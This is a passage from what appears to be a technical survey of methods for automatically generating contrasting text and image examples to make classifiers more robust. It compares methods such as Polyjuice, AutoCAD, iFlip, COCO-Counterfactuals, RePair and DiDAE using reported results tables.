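As Gardner and colleagues pointed out, a program that edits examples reliably would usually need to be able to do the task already. Experts can write the edits for a test set, but training may need many times more edits. Automatic methods avoid this problem by taking the new answer from another source, such as existing annotations, a document that contains a different answer, a second model, or a person who only checks the result.

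### Rules that rewrite a question

Rules can generate and label contrasting examples when a dataset already records the facts needed to compute the new answer. GQA, a dataset of questions about photographs, has a scene graph for each photograph that lists the objects, their attributes and their relative positions. Bitton, Stanovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Automatic Generation of Contrast Sets from Scene Graphs*, wrote rules for six common question patterns, such as "Is there X near the Y?"

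One photograph shows a puddle and a fence, and the original question is whether there is a fence near the puddle. The program matches the question to its pattern, picks out "fence" and "puddle", and draws another object at random, such as a wall. It then checks that the scene graph contains no wall. The new question is whether there is a wall near the puddle, and it is labelled "no". If the program can't find a replacement that gives a definite new answer, it skips the question.

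The six patterns match only about 22% of GQA's validation questions and 8% of its training questions. Wrong labels come mainly from mistakes in the graphs. For example, if the annotators overlooked a wall, the computed answer is wrong. Crowd workers gave the expected answer to 72.3% of the edited questions and 76.6% of the originals, and Bitton and colleagues attribute most of the difference to such mistakes. Adding 80,000 edited questions to the training data raised the accuracy of LXMERT, a model that reads images and text, from 67.2% to 77.2% on edited questions. But the training and test edits came from the same rules, so this gain is weak evidence that the model would do better on other kinds of change.

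### Trained editors

Most text comes without a scene graph. In *Polyjuice*, Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) instead trained GPT-2, an early language model, to edit sentences for any task. They collected 186,451 pairs of similar sentences, mostly from existing datasets, and tagged each pair with one of eight kinds of change, such as negation, insertion or a different quantity. The user gives Polyjuice a sentence and can choose the kind of change and blank out the words to replace. Given "A dog is embraced by the woman" and the tag for quantity, it writes "Three dogs are embraced by the woman". A filter then removes outputs to which GPT-2 assigns a far lower probability than the original.

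Polyjuice leaves labelling, the hardest part, to people. It still saves time, because crowd workers needed about 36 seconds per inference example, including work that the researchers later discarded, compared with about two minutes to write an edit from scratch. Depending on the task, 40% to 63% of the edits had the same label as the original.

Polyjuice's edits are often fluent but do little to improve a classifier. In a pilot on inference and duplicate-question detection, randomly chosen edits seemed no more useful than the same number of ordinary examples. Wu and colleagues therefore aimed the edits at particular words, such as the preposition in "His surfboard is beneath him". Adding 1,574 of these edits to 20,000 SNLI examples raised accuracy on one challenge set from 54.5% to 57.7%, while the same number of human edits raised it to 55.8%. Accuracy did not improve on ordinary SNLI and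 MNLI examples. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022) reports a simpler fault in Polyjuice, which left the placeholder for a blank in some outputs.

Polyjuice was trained on sentence pairs, and *TIGTEC* (2023) points out that such pairs do not exist for every classification task. *AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) needs only an ordinary labeled dataset, without sentence pairs or human labels for the new texts. The method trains a classifier and uses gradients to find the words that most affect its output. It masks these words, and T5, a language model pretrained to fill gaps in text, generates replacements to suit a different label. The method keeps an edit only if the same classifier predicts the intended label for the edited text.

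T5 has to learn to take the requested label into account. Let $z$ be the masked words, $x - z$ the rest of the text, $y$ the correct label and $\hat{y}$ any other label. Training minimizes

$$-\sum_t \log P(z_t \mid z_{<t}, x-z, y) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{\hat{y} \neq y} \sum_t \log\bigl(1 - P(z_t \mid z_{<t}, x-z, \hat{y})\bigr)$$

The first term rewards T5 for restoring the original words when it receives the correct label. The second penalizes it for restoring them when it receives a wrong label, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding the second term raised the share of generated SNLI edits that changed the label from 42% to 69%.

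The classifier is the weak point because it was trained on the same biased data that the edits are supposed to correct. If it treats "not" as a sign of contradiction, it may select "not" for editing and then accept an edit that changes nothing else of importance. Wen and colleagues reduce this risk by editing only examples that the classifier labels correctly. Even so, the words it selected only partly matched those that people had marked as relevant, with an F1 score (a measure of overlap from 0 to 1) of 0.46.

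With 20,000 SNLI examples as the starting point, training on the edits still raised BERT's average accuracy on six out-of-domain and challenge tests from 60.4% to 68.4%. The larger and stronger RoBERTa-large improved from 75.1% to 78.3%. Human edits gave 65.4% for BERT and 78.1% for RoBERTa-large, but people had edited only a subset of the examples, whereas AutoCAD attempted every example that its classifier got right.

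### Finding the answer before writing the question

An edited question may have no answer. If an editor changes "Who is the captain of the Richmond Football Club?" to ask about 2050, nobody can answer it. Paranjape, Lamm and Tenney (2021), in *Retrieval-guided Counterfactual Generation for QA*, avoid this with a method called retrieve-generate-filter, which finds a new answer first and then writes a question to fit it.

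The input is a question with a Wikipedia passage and a short answer. A search model finds other passages that nearly answer the question and marks a different answer in each. For the Richmond question, one is Jeff Hogg. T5 then writes 15 candidate questions for each new answer, such as "Who captained the team in 1994?" Six question-answering models answer the candidates, and the method keeps those for which at least five give the intended answer. From these it selects the question that differs from the original by the fewest words. The output is a complete training example, with a passage, a question and an answer.

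The filter removed only about 5% of the candidates, and in a hand-checked sample the share of faulty examples fell only from 30% to 25%. The six models probably share many mistakes, because they had the same design and training data and differed only in their random starting points.

Paranjape and colleagues trained a model on 90,000 original and 90,000 generated examples. Although some of the generated examples contained errors, adding them raised the share of exactly correct answers on biomedical questions from 35.9% to 42.9%. On questions from the original source, the share fell from 70.9% to 70.2%. When they used randomly chosen passages instead of near misses, the biomedical share fell to 32.6%, although the generated data contained a similar share of errors. The benefit therefore seems to come from questions close to the originals rather than from the extra data.

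Paranjape and colleagues also trained models on a single kind of edit. Some edits change the person or object a question is about, and others change what is asked about it. On generated test pairs, training on either kind helped with the other, which they contrast with the harm that Joshi and He found from narrow edits. Their results on human-written edits look more like Joshi and He's. On the Quoref contrast set, models that answered the original question correctly also answered the edited one correctly 44.9% of the time when trained without generated data and 48.9% when trained on all kinds of edit, but only 40.5% when every edit changed the person or object.

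Later work has kept the retrieval step but changed the text generator. *CATfOOD* (2023), for instance, prompts large language models to write both the question and the answer.

### Revising until the label flips

A large language model can attempt an edit from a plain instruction, but its first attempt often leaves the label unchanged. *Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes iFlip, a method for revising these edits. Given a text and a target label, the language model writes an edit and a trained classifier labels it. If the classifier does not give the target label, the language model receives feedback and tries again, until it succeeds or reaches a fixed number of rounds. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that most affected its prediction, or a critique written by the language model itself.

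Wang and colleagues compared iFlip with three other methods that prompt a language model. In FIZLE, the prompt only requests a minimal edit that changes the label. In CGG, it also lists the quarter of the words that matter most to the classifier. In Causal What-Ifs, the model reflects on its edit and revises it without outside feedback. The table gives each method's flip rate, which is the percentage of edits that changed a BERT classifier's prediction. OLMo2-7B, a small open model, made all the edits.

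| Method | IMDb film reviews | AG News topics | SNLI, premise edited | SNLI, hypothesis edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CGG | 88.5 | 51.0 | 16.9 | 25.3 |
| FIZLE | 58.5 | 30.8 | 30.5 | 40.4 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 89.0 | 40.0 | 41.3 | 48.7 |
| iFlip, no feedback | 96.4 | 74.2 | 50.8 | 77.8 |
| iFlip, random words | 97.0 | 79.4 | 67.2 | 76.4 |
| iFlip, confidence | 96.4 | 78.4 | 66.0 | 82.6 |
| iFlip, important words (SHAP) | 96.8 | 80.2 | 58.7 | 76.0 |
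| iFlip, written critique | 98.4 | 73.5 | 63.8 | 77.0 |

All versions of iFlip beat the other methods, but the content of the feedback made little difference. Pointing the model to random words worked about as well as most of the real signals, and on SNLI premises it worked best. Most of the advantage appears to come from trying repeatedly and stopping at the first success. Without the stopping rule, later revisions undid some successful edits.

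These flip rates also overstate how well iFlip works, because the same BERT classifier decides when to stop editing and whether the label has flipped. A high rate means that iFlip usually finds a text that BERT classifies differently, even if the correct label hasn't changed. With the ten times larger Llama 3.3-70B as editor, the best flip rate on SNLI premises was 59.2%, lower than the small model's 67.2%. The small model is unlikely to be better at inference, so it may just happen to make more edits that BERT misclassifies.

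Training on the edits is a more independent test. The next table shows accuracy in percent after training on the original data plus each method's edits, again with OLMo2-7B as the editor. All columns except the second use ordinary test examples.

| Edits added | IMDb | IMDb, edited by people | AG News | SNLI, premise edits | SNLI, hypothesis edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.9 | 50.1 | 66.9 | 40.9 | 40.9 |
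| Human | 92.7 | 91.3 | – | 42.3 | 58.4 |
| CGG | 61.4 | 70.8 | 46.3 | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| FIZLE | 79.9 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 36.9 | 40.3 |
| Causal What-Ifs | 91.9 | 84.5 | 73.5 | 35.2 | 36.4 |
| iFlip, confidence | 87.9 | 71.1 | 78.6 | 38.5 | 44.1 |
| iFlip, important words (SHAP) | 91.3 | 90.3 | 80.3 | 37.4 | 40.3 |
| iFlip, written critique | 90.7 | 72.0 | 81.8 | 40.4 | 37.5 |

Training on iFlip's edits helped a great deal for film reviews and news. On film reviews, edits guided by important words were nearly as good as human ones. The written critique produced more flips there, but its edits left the classifier 18 points worse on reviews edited by people, so flip rate is a poor guide to how useful edits are for training. On SNLI, every version of iFlip that edited premises did worse than adding no edits. Among the versions that edited hypotheses, only the one with confidence feedback helped, and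 human edits were far better. The SNLI baseline was not far above the 33% expected from guessing.

### Where the new label comes from

The easiest way to label an edit is to assume it has the label the generator was meant to produce. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, labelled reviews this way after a language model had written them to reverse the sentiment of existing ones. They read a sample of 50 reviews from one version of their method and found that only about half had changed sentiment.

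A small edit can change a text's correct label. For example, "This movie is great" stops being praise when it becomes "This movie is supposed to be great". Researchers working on adversarial examples often assume that the label stays the same, which takes little effort but would mislabel the edited sentence. Labelling it with an existing classifier is not much safer, since the word "great" may lead the classifier to label both sentences positive.

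Balashankar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Classifier Robustness through Active Generation of Pairwise Counterfactuals*, looked for a compromise between these assumptions and full human labeling. They took 1,000 Polyjuice edits of short film reviews and had people label only 100. They trained a second classifier on those 100 to predict an edit's label from the original text, the original's label and the edited text. This is easier than labeling a text from scratch, because the classifier only has to learn when a change reverses the label. In the fullest version, it also receives the first classifier's predictions for both texts. The second classifier then labeled the other 900 edits.

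The table shows how the labeling method affected error rates, in percent, on reviews from other sources. The last row adds active generation, in which the system looks for new edits whose labels are most uncertain.

| Labels for the other 900 edits | IMDb | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edits used | 9.2 | 15.7 | 20.0 |
| Same as the original, except for negations | 11.3 | 15.9 | 21.5 |
| First classifier's prediction | 9.3 | 15.8 | 20.5 |
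| Pairwise classifier | 7.2 | 13.1 | 17.2 |
| Pairwise classifier with active generation | 7.2 | 10.4 | 12.9 |

Edits labelled using the two simple assumptions were useless or slightly harmful. Edits with better labels helped, and the choice of edits also mattered. On held-out Polyjuice edits, much of the improvement came from the 100 human labels alone. For negations, training on just those labels cut the error from 19.1% to 4.5%, and the full method cut it to 2.2%. When Balashankar and colleagues left all negations out of training, the error on negations was 11.2%, so varied edits were still needed even with good labels.

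### Small changes against varied ones

Researchers usually judge generated edits by flip rate, closeness to the original, fluency and diversity. The flip rate is the share of edits that change the label, normally according to a classifier. Researchers often measure closeness by edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. They usually measure fluency by perplexity, which is low when the text is predictable to a language model. One measure of diversity is self-BLEU, which scores the overlap between edits, so a lower value means more variety.

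Closeness and diversity pull in different directions. Take the sentence "It is great for kids" and three edits of it:

- "It is not great for kids" adds one word and reverses the opinion. If every edit in a dataset does this, each is as small as possible, but together they teach one kind of change and make "not" a new shortcut.
- "It is great for no one" takes two word changes. It also reverses the opinion, in a way that human editors may overlook, and a classifier has to read past "great" to notice.
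- "It is great to meet you" takes three word changes and adds still more variety, but it is no longer a review, so the comparison with the original teaches nothing about sentiment.

Wu and colleagues measured this trade-off on 300 sentences. RoBERTa, which could only swap single words, stayed closest to the originals, with a length-adjusted edit distance of 0.14, but its outputs were the least varied, with a self-BLEU of 0.47. GPT-2 without special training had a self-BLEU of 0.18 and a distance of 0.70. Polyjuice fell between them on both measures, with a self-BLEU of 0.34 and a distance of 0.25.

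### The case for looser edits

Howard and colleagues argue that minimal edits often change too little. In one of their examples, a reviewer unfortunately had to rent a Dreamcast to play a game, but could not wait to buy it for the PS2. An automatic editor replaced "Unfortunately" with "Fortunately", but the review was still positive. Their own method kept most of the sentence but changed the ending so that the reviewer could not recommend the game.

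The method first uses ConceptNet, a database of everyday concepts, to extract topic words such as "Dreamcast" and "PS2". A version of GPT-2 trained only on text with the opposite sentiment then writes a new review, while a search procedure favors outputs that contain the topic words. In the looser version of the method, GPT-2 starts from only the first word of the original review, while in the tighter version it starts from the review's longest neutral opening.

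Howard and colleagues compared these edits with human edits and with minimal edits from two automatic methods, one by Yang and colleagues and one by Wang and Culotta. The first three columns describe the edits, and the last three give a classifier's accuracy in percent after training on 8,173 original sentences and 2,203 edits from each source.

| Source of edits | Edit distance | Perplexity | Distinct-2 | IMDb contrast set | Twitter | Amazon |
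|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | – | – | – | 86.9 | 77.9 | 90.4 |
| Yang and colleagues | 8 | 29.1 | 0.56 | 86.7 | 77.0 | 90.0 |
| Wang and Culotta | 13 | 65.6 | 0.58 | 89.4 | 77.6 | 91.0 |
| Human editors | 20 | 19.3 | 0.49 | 92.8 | 80.3 | 91.9 |
| NeuroCounterfactuals, tighter | 48 | 12.7 | 0.45 | 90.0 | 78.7 | 91.9 |
| NeuroCounterfactuals, looser | 89 | 14.1 | 0.38 | 88.2 | 78.9 | 91.8 |

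The looser edits were more fluent than the automatic minimal ones and more useful on the new domains, though by only one or two points. They were less diverse as measured by distinct-2, the share of two-word sequences that are different from one another, which was lower for both versions than for any of the minimal edits. Human edits, which were much closer to the originals, matched the looser edits on Amazon reviews and did better on Twitter and on the contrast set.

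Generated texts seem to be most useful for training when they change more than a single word but stay closer to the original than a new review would. Howard and colleagues generated several candidates for each original and kept either the closest or the most distant. Keeping the closest gave better results on the contrast set (89.3% against 88.4%) and on the Twitter and Amazon data. Without the topic words, the generator produced very fluent text, with a perplexity of 4.6, but the text had almost nothing in common with the originals and was less useful for training.

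### Edits that must leave other opinions alone

When a text expresses several opinions, an edit may need to change only one of them. If the task is to judge the opinion of the battery in "The battery is excellent, but the screen is dull", a good edit reverses that opinion and leaves the one about the screen untouched. If both change together, the classifier can still use one opinion to guess the other, as in the beer reviews where the opinion of taste served as a proxy for the opinion of smell.

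*Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Rafiuddin, Pavuluri and Sen, 2026) describes a system that changes one opinion in a text while keeping the others the same. The system finds the phrase that expresses the target opinion, and a language model rewrites only that phrase or its clause, for example from "lasts all day" to "drains quickly". A second step repairs the grammar. The system then checks whether the rest of the text has kept its meaning by comparing graphs of how the people and things in it are related before and after the edit. It rejects an edit if the target opinion has not changed, if another opinion has changed, or if the result contradicts itself, for example by calling a trackpad "poor and smooth". It also sets limits on fluency, similarity and edit size.

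Of the edits that passed the filter, 92.4% changed the target opinion and 91.1% preserved the others, compared with 84.8% and 64.2% for a language model given only the instruction. Without the check on other opinions, the share that changed the target rose to 94.1%, but the share that preserved the others fell to 69.6%. Tuning a method only for flip rate would therefore raise its score but make its edits worse. A classifier made these judgments, so its mistakes affect both the filter and the scores.

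Adding the edits to the training data raised ordinary accuracy from 87.2% to 88.4%. On counterfactual test pairs, where the model must change its answer for the edited aspect but not for the others, the score rose from 62.8% to 74.6%, compared with 68.7% when the edits came from the plain instruction.

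## How are images changed to make contrasting examples?

Changing one object in a picture, unlike changing one word in a caption, often requires changing other parts too. If an editor replaces the remote control in a child's hand with a toy of a different shape, the editor also has to adjust the child's fingers, move the shadow, and invent whatever the remote hid. Researchers can avoid this work by asking two questions about one unchanged photograph, or by rearranging real objects in front of a camera.

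Changing one part of an image may require changing others. *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling* (2026) describes an editing system in which a vision-language model (a model that takes both images and text) first lists the concepts in a picture and their consequences. In one example, sunny weather implies a clear background and dry hair. Leaving the hair wet would change fewer pixels but make the picture less believable. However, each extra change gives a classifier another way to tell the original from the edited picture without using the weather.

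Editing also leaves traces. Programs often have to rebuild a photograph before editing it, and one common way of doing so smooths away fine detail, as Bender, Kunz and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models*. If a training set combines untouched photographs labeled "true" with edited ones labeled "false", a classifier can score well by checking for smoothness. Turning cats into dogs and dogs into cats helps, because it makes the traces equally common under both labels. But a neural network can still combine the traces with the unchanged background. For example, if a cat on a red sofa was edited into a dog, the network can learn that a red sofa with traces of editing means "dog".

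A safer remedy is to put both pictures through the same generator. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) did this in *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* when they built a test from pictures that defy expectations, such as a diamond-shaped stop sign. They used Google's Gemini to generate or regenerate the ordinary pictures too, so that a model could not distinguish the two groups by their source.

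### Replacing a photograph, or part of one

The simplest way to make a contrasting image is to swap in a similar photograph, as the editors of the NLVR2 contrast set did. Both photographs are real, so neither has traces of editing, but the editor has little control over what differs between them. Le, Lal and Howard (2023) argue in *COCO-Counterfactuals* that nobody could collect closely matched pairs from existing datasets, because even photographs that fit the same caption vary enormously. A classifier trained on loosely matched pairs may learn to use the lighting or the background instead of the intended difference.

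Masking gives more control. The editor marks a region of the photograph and either blanks it out, which leaves an unnatural patch, or has a model fill it in to match the surroundings (inpainting). Pixels outside the region stay the same, but the region rarely has the exact shape of the object. *EditInspector* (2025), a benchmark for checking image edits, includes an edit that turns a stop sign into a lollipop. The mask overlapped a truck and a small car, and an object detector's confidence scores for both were much lower after the edit.

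### Generating both pictures of a pair

Most recent methods use a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. It makes a new image by starting from random noise and removing a little at a time, with a caption guiding each step.

A small change in the caption can lead a diffusion model to produce a completely different picture. Le and colleagues give the example of a child lounging with a remote or with a toy. If the model generates the two images separately, the child's face, pose and clothes may change along with the object. Le and colleagues use a three-stage method to keep these details fixed.

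The first stage edits a caption from MS-COCO, a large collection of captioned photographs. A language model generates ten replacements for each noun, and the program discards any that are not nouns. It then scores each new caption's similarity to the original and keeps those that score between 0.8 and 0.91, which have a different subject but a related topic. From these it picks the most predictable caption, as measured by GPT-2. For example, "Two men work in the kitchen of a restaurant" becomes "Two men work in the kitchen of a house".

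In the second stage, the diffusion model Stable Diffusion generates an image from each of the two captions, using a technique called Prompt-to-Prompt. The model's attention maps record which parts of the image each word affects. Prompt-to-Prompt shares these maps between the two images, so most of the layout stays the same. Sharing the maps for too many steps prevents the new object from taking its proper shape, while sharing them for too few changes the rest of the scene. The right number varies, so the program generates 100 image pairs for each caption pair and chooses the number of steps at random each time.

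The third stage selects one pair using CLIP, a model that turns images and captions into vectors (called embeddings) so that matching ones lie close together. Each picture must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.2 with its own caption. Among the pairs that pass, the program picks the one with the highest value of

$$\cos\bigl(E_T(C_c) - E_T(C_o),\; E_I(I_c) - E_I(I_o)\bigr)$$

Here $C_o$ and $C_c$ are the original and edited captions, $I_o$ and $I_c$ are their pictures, and $E_T$ and $E_I$ are CLIP's text and image encoders. The value is high when the pictures differ in the same way as the captions. Le and colleagues started with 25,014 captions, generated about 2.45 million pairs of pictures, and kept 17,410 pairs.

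They then trained CLIP further and tested how well it matched captions to photographs from another collection, Flickr30K. The average of six retrieval scores was 84.1 before this training and 89.1 after training on 13,928 real image-caption pairs. Replacing half of the real pairs with generated ones did not change the average, and adding about 20,900 generated pairs to all the real ones raised it to 89.5. On six image recognition datasets, the half-generated mixture averaged 79.5%, compared with 78.9% for real data alone. About three quarters of that gain came from one dataset, CIFAR-100. Larger amounts of generated data lowered the average.

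So the generated pairs were about as useful as real ones, but Le and colleagues did not compare them with the same number of unrelated generated pictures, so there is little evidence about whether the contrast within each pair helped. More generally, Giakoumoglou, Giakoumoglou and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes Synthetic Hard Negatives Work in Vision-Language Pretraining?* that a diffusion model brings in knowledge from its own training data, which may overlap with the test benchmarks. A small gain from generated images may therefore come from that knowledge instead of from better training examples.

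### Correcting the mistakes of an image search

Newer editors can change a real photograph by following a written instruction. *Distill the Visual Evidence, Not Just the Answer* (2026) uses one on photographs that come with multiple-choice questions. The paper prompts for one wrong option that a single local edit could make true, and rules out any edit that would leave two plausible answers. Editing succeeded for 4,396 of 5,079 photographs (86.6%) and cost about 643 yuan in total.

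Such a system still needs a way to choose which details to change. *RePair* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) bases that choice on a model's mistakes. It uses CLIP to search a set of photographs for the best match to each caption, and looks for cases where the wrong photograph ranks first. For a caption about someone playing chess alone, for example, CLIP retrieved an outdoor photograph of several players. The retrieved photograph already shows nearly everything in the caption, so a small correction is enough to make it match.

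Before editing, a Gemini model checks that the caption describes its own photograph and that the retrieved photograph is not also an acceptable match. It then writes an instruction for the smallest correction to the retrieved photograph, in this case to leave only one player. An image editor, Flux2-9B, produces three versions, and the program keeps the one whose CLIP embedding is closest to that of the unedited photograph. The corrected photograph matches the caption, and the unedited one becomes a hard negative, meaning a near match that is wrong in one detail. Usually, an editor instead takes a correct example and makes it wrong.

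Liu and colleagues do the same in the other direction, by correcting captions that CLIP wrongly retrieves for a photograph. They produced about 60,000 edited images and 47,000 edited captions. They compared these with data from several older methods, using the same version of CLIP and, where a method needed pictures, the same image generator. Among the older methods, SugarCrepe adds only wrong captions, while TripletCLIP writes a wrong caption and generates a new picture for it without using the original. The table shows the percentage of searches in which the correct item came first.

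| Added training data | Flickr30K, finding captions | Flickr30K, finding images | COCO, finding captions | COCO, finding images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9 | 74.6 | 60.5 | 44.2 |
| TripletCLIP | 85.1 | 73.5 | 56.1 | 43.2 |
| COCO-Counterfactuals | 88.0 | 74.6 | 60.3 | 44.6 |
| SugarCrepe | 89.0 | 74.6 | 61.9 | 45.1 |
| RePair | 90.1 | 76.4 | 62.6 | 46.1 |

RePair gained about two points on each test. The images that TripletCLIP generates from scratch hurt performance, and the more closely matched pairs from the COCO-Counterfactuals method had almost no effect.

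Further experiments on the COCO data suggest that the gain depends on both selecting CLIP's mistakes and correcting them. When Liu and colleagues edited examples chosen without regard to CLIP's mistakes, accuracy was 60.5% for captions and 43.7% for images, no better than with no added data. When they used the wrongly retrieved items as hard negatives without editing them, accuracy was 60.8% for captions and 44.2% for images. Using the unedited items is close to swapping in a similar photograph, so the correction seems to add something that a similar photograph doesn't.

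The gain also depends on how the edited items are grouped during training. RePair normally compares each corrected item with its uncorrected version in a small separate group. When Liu and colleagues mixed the edited items into ordinary training batches instead, nearly all of the gain disappeared, and accuracy at finding images was 44.4%.

The quality of the image editor has a similarly large effect. Accuracy at finding images was 43.9% with InstructPix2Pix, an older editor, slightly below the result with no edits. It was 46.4% with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

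These tests use new photographs from the same collections as the training data, so they don't show whether the benefit carries over to other sources. Liu and colleagues also used the ARO benchmark, which tests whether a model matches attributes and relationships to the right objects. The score rose from 62.6% to 64.8% on attributes and from 51.6% to 53.0% on relationships, where guessing would give 50%. A larger version of CLIP gained less from RePair, 1.5 points for finding captions and 0.8 for finding images.

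### Moving an image across a classifier's boundary

Many image classifiers have no captions to edit, but a program can change an image little by little until the classifier gives it a different label. Researchers developed such methods to explain classifiers, since the smallest change that alters a decision shows what the decision depended on. Some of these methods use the classifier while a diffusion model is still removing noise. According to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026), this makes them fragile, because the classifier must work reliably on noisy images.

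A more serious problem is that the classifier's boundary may be in the wrong place. *LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with handwritten digits. A program that turns an 8 into a 6 will usually stop as soon as the classifier outputs "6", when the image may still lack the features of a real 6. If the image is then added to the training set with the label "6", it teaches the classifier to repeat its own mistake. In the extreme case, the program produces an adversarial example, in which the digit has not visibly changed.

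LeapFactual also tries to push the image past the true boundary. It works on a compressed representation of the image, repeatedly removing some of the information about the current class and then adding information about the target class. An ordinary edit stops when the classifier's answer changes. A "reliable" edit, as Cao and colleagues call it, continues past that point, and in each further round the adding step is slightly larger than the removing step, so the features of the target class become stronger.

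They tested both kinds of edit on a classifier that sorts photographs of galaxies into ten types. For each training image, they made an edited version for every other class and labeled it with that class. The classifier was 81.1% accurate when trained on a fifth of the real photographs and 85.3% accurate when trained on all of them. Adding a tenth of the ordinary edits to the smaller set lowered accuracy to 79.8%, and adding all of them lowered it to 79.7%, so nearly all of the drop came from the first tenth. Adding a tenth of the reliable edits raised accuracy to 81.6%, and adding all of them raised it to 82.4%, which closed about 30% of the gap between the smaller set and the full set.

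Bender and colleagues instead take edited images that cross the boundary and add them to the training set with their original labels. Their system, DiDAE, uses a large pretrained model, which stays fixed, to turn the image into a vector. A "dictionary" lists directions in the space of these vectors, each of which should correspond to one concept, such as hair color. DiDAE moves the vector along one direction, as far as the highest or lowest value seen in real images, and a diffusion model generates an image from the result. DiDAE also stores details that the vector leaves out, such as pose and texture, to keep the rest of the picture the same.

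A "teacher", either a person or another classifier, then checks each edit that changed the classifier's answer. If the edit changed the feature that determines the label, the program discards it. If the edit changed only a spurious feature, the program adds the image to the training set with its old label, which trains the classifier to ignore that feature. Edits that change only a spurious feature avoid the risk of partial editing in Joshi and He's linear model.

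Bender and colleagues tested DiDAE on three datasets in which they had strengthened a shortcut until it predicted the label in at least 98% of training images. They measured accuracy separately for each combination of label and shortcut and averaged the results. Their main measure, called Gain, is the share of the remaining error that training on the edits removes:

$$\text{Gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{100 - \text{accuracy before}} \times 100$$

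The table compares DiDAE with SCE, a slower method that some of the same researchers developed earlier. Both supplied 800 edited images for training.

| Dataset | Correct feature | Shortcut | Gain with DiDAE | Gain with SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (faces) | Blond hair | Sex | 35.5 | 23.4 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue samples) | Tumor | Hospital | 35.0 | 22.2 |
| Square (artificial images) | Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 77.0 | 90.6 |

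DiDAE did better than SCE on faces and worse on the artificial images. On tissue samples, the difference between the two methods is uncertain because DiDAE's Gain varied by about 10 points from run to run and SCE had only one run. DiDAE produces about 14 edited faces per second, compared with 0.02 for SCE.

The face results also show why changing a classifier's prediction is a poor measure of an edit's quality. SCE made an edit that changed the predictions of both the classifier and a second, separately trained one for 96.5% of faces, compared with 58.9% for DiDAE. But SCE often did this by adding masks and textures that look nothing like a real face. Both classifiers had learned from the same kind of data, so one pattern could change both predictions. Flip rates for edited text have the same weakness.

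The main results also rely on a teacher that would rarely be available, a classifier trained on data without the shortcut, and anyone who had one could use it directly. In another version, a person replaces this teacher, looking at sample edits for each direction and deciding once whether that direction is spurious. In single runs, this worked as well as the ideal teacher on the artificial images (80.1 against 79.2) but much worse on faces (20.9 against 32.7). For faces, Bender and colleagues had also built the dictionary from labels for hair color and sex, so they knew the shortcut in advance.

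DiDAE can also search for unknown shortcuts. It ranks thousands of directions by how often an edit along each one changes the classifier's answer. For a classifier that tells freight cars from passenger cars, one of the top directions was a view down a railway track. After training on edits along that direction, average accuracy rose from 96.4% to 97.2%, a Gain of about 22. This is weak evidence, because the test set had only 28 freight cars and 17 passenger cars with tracks, and one photograph in either group moves the average by about a point. Many of the track edits also redrew the whole scene instead of changing only the track.

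### Who checks the edits, and what they find

*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes an automatic check that finds the object named in the editing instruction, outlines it, and compares the original and edited pictures pixel by pixel. An edit passes if colors and shapes change enough inside the outline and very little outside it. This can detect a damaged background, but not whether the new object is the right one.

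For COCO-Counterfactuals, professional annotators looked at every picture and chose which of the two captions fitted it better. They chose the intended caption for 73.2% of the pictures and the other caption for 13.3%. For the rest, they judged that neither caption fitted or that both did. They chose the intended caption more often for pictures generated from the original captions (79.1%) than for those generated from edited ones (67.3%), perhaps because the shared attention maps kept some new objects from appearing properly. A pair is a sound contrast only if both pictures match their captions, which these figures imply was true of between 46% and 67% of the pairs.

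Le and colleagues found that removing the pictures that failed this check made almost no difference to training, and they concluded that such errors do little harm to training. But the generated pairs had little effect on the scores even before this filtering, so any benefit from removing the faulty ones would have been hard to detect.

Annotators examined a sample of 800 RePair edits, half to captions and half to images. The table shows the percentage that met each criterion.

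| Criterion | Edited captions | Edited images |
|---|---|---|
| Matches what the search asked for | 96.5 | 95.0 |
| Keeps the rest of the content | 99.3 | 94.8 |
| Changes no more than necessary | 96.8 | 89.8 |
| Forms a valid contrast overall | 95.5 | 89.5 |

Edited images were about as likely as edited captions to contain the correction, but they more often also changed something else. Of the 42 image edits that failed overall, 21 redrew the scene and 20 did not make the full correction. No caption edits failed because they rewrote the surrounding content. Some of the incomplete corrections may come from the selection rule, which selects the version closest to the unedited photograph without checking whether the correction worked.

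Wang and colleagues checked their test set more strictly. Two annotators labeled each picture without knowing the intended answer, and they kept a picture only if both annotators gave that answer and found its quality acceptable. This is practical for a test set of about a thousand pictures, but much harder for a training set the size of RePair's, where annotators saw fewer than 1% of the edits.

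Human checkers are also unlikely to notice the traces of editing that a classifier could use as a shortcut. Annotators found a visible generation flaw in only one of the 400 edited images from RePair, but a neural network can pick up statistical patterns that people don't see. Training a separate classifier to tell edited images from unedited ones would be a more direct check. If it succeeds on new images, a model trained on the pairs could be using the same traces.

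## How does a training procedure use the pairs?

The simplest procedure adds the edited examples to the training set and trains as before. Most classifiers train on the cross-entropy loss, which for an input $x$ with correct label $y$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

Here $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model assigns to the correct label. The loss is near zero when this probability is near 1 and grows as the probability falls. At each step, the procedure takes a small random batch of examples and adjusts the model's weights to lower their average loss.

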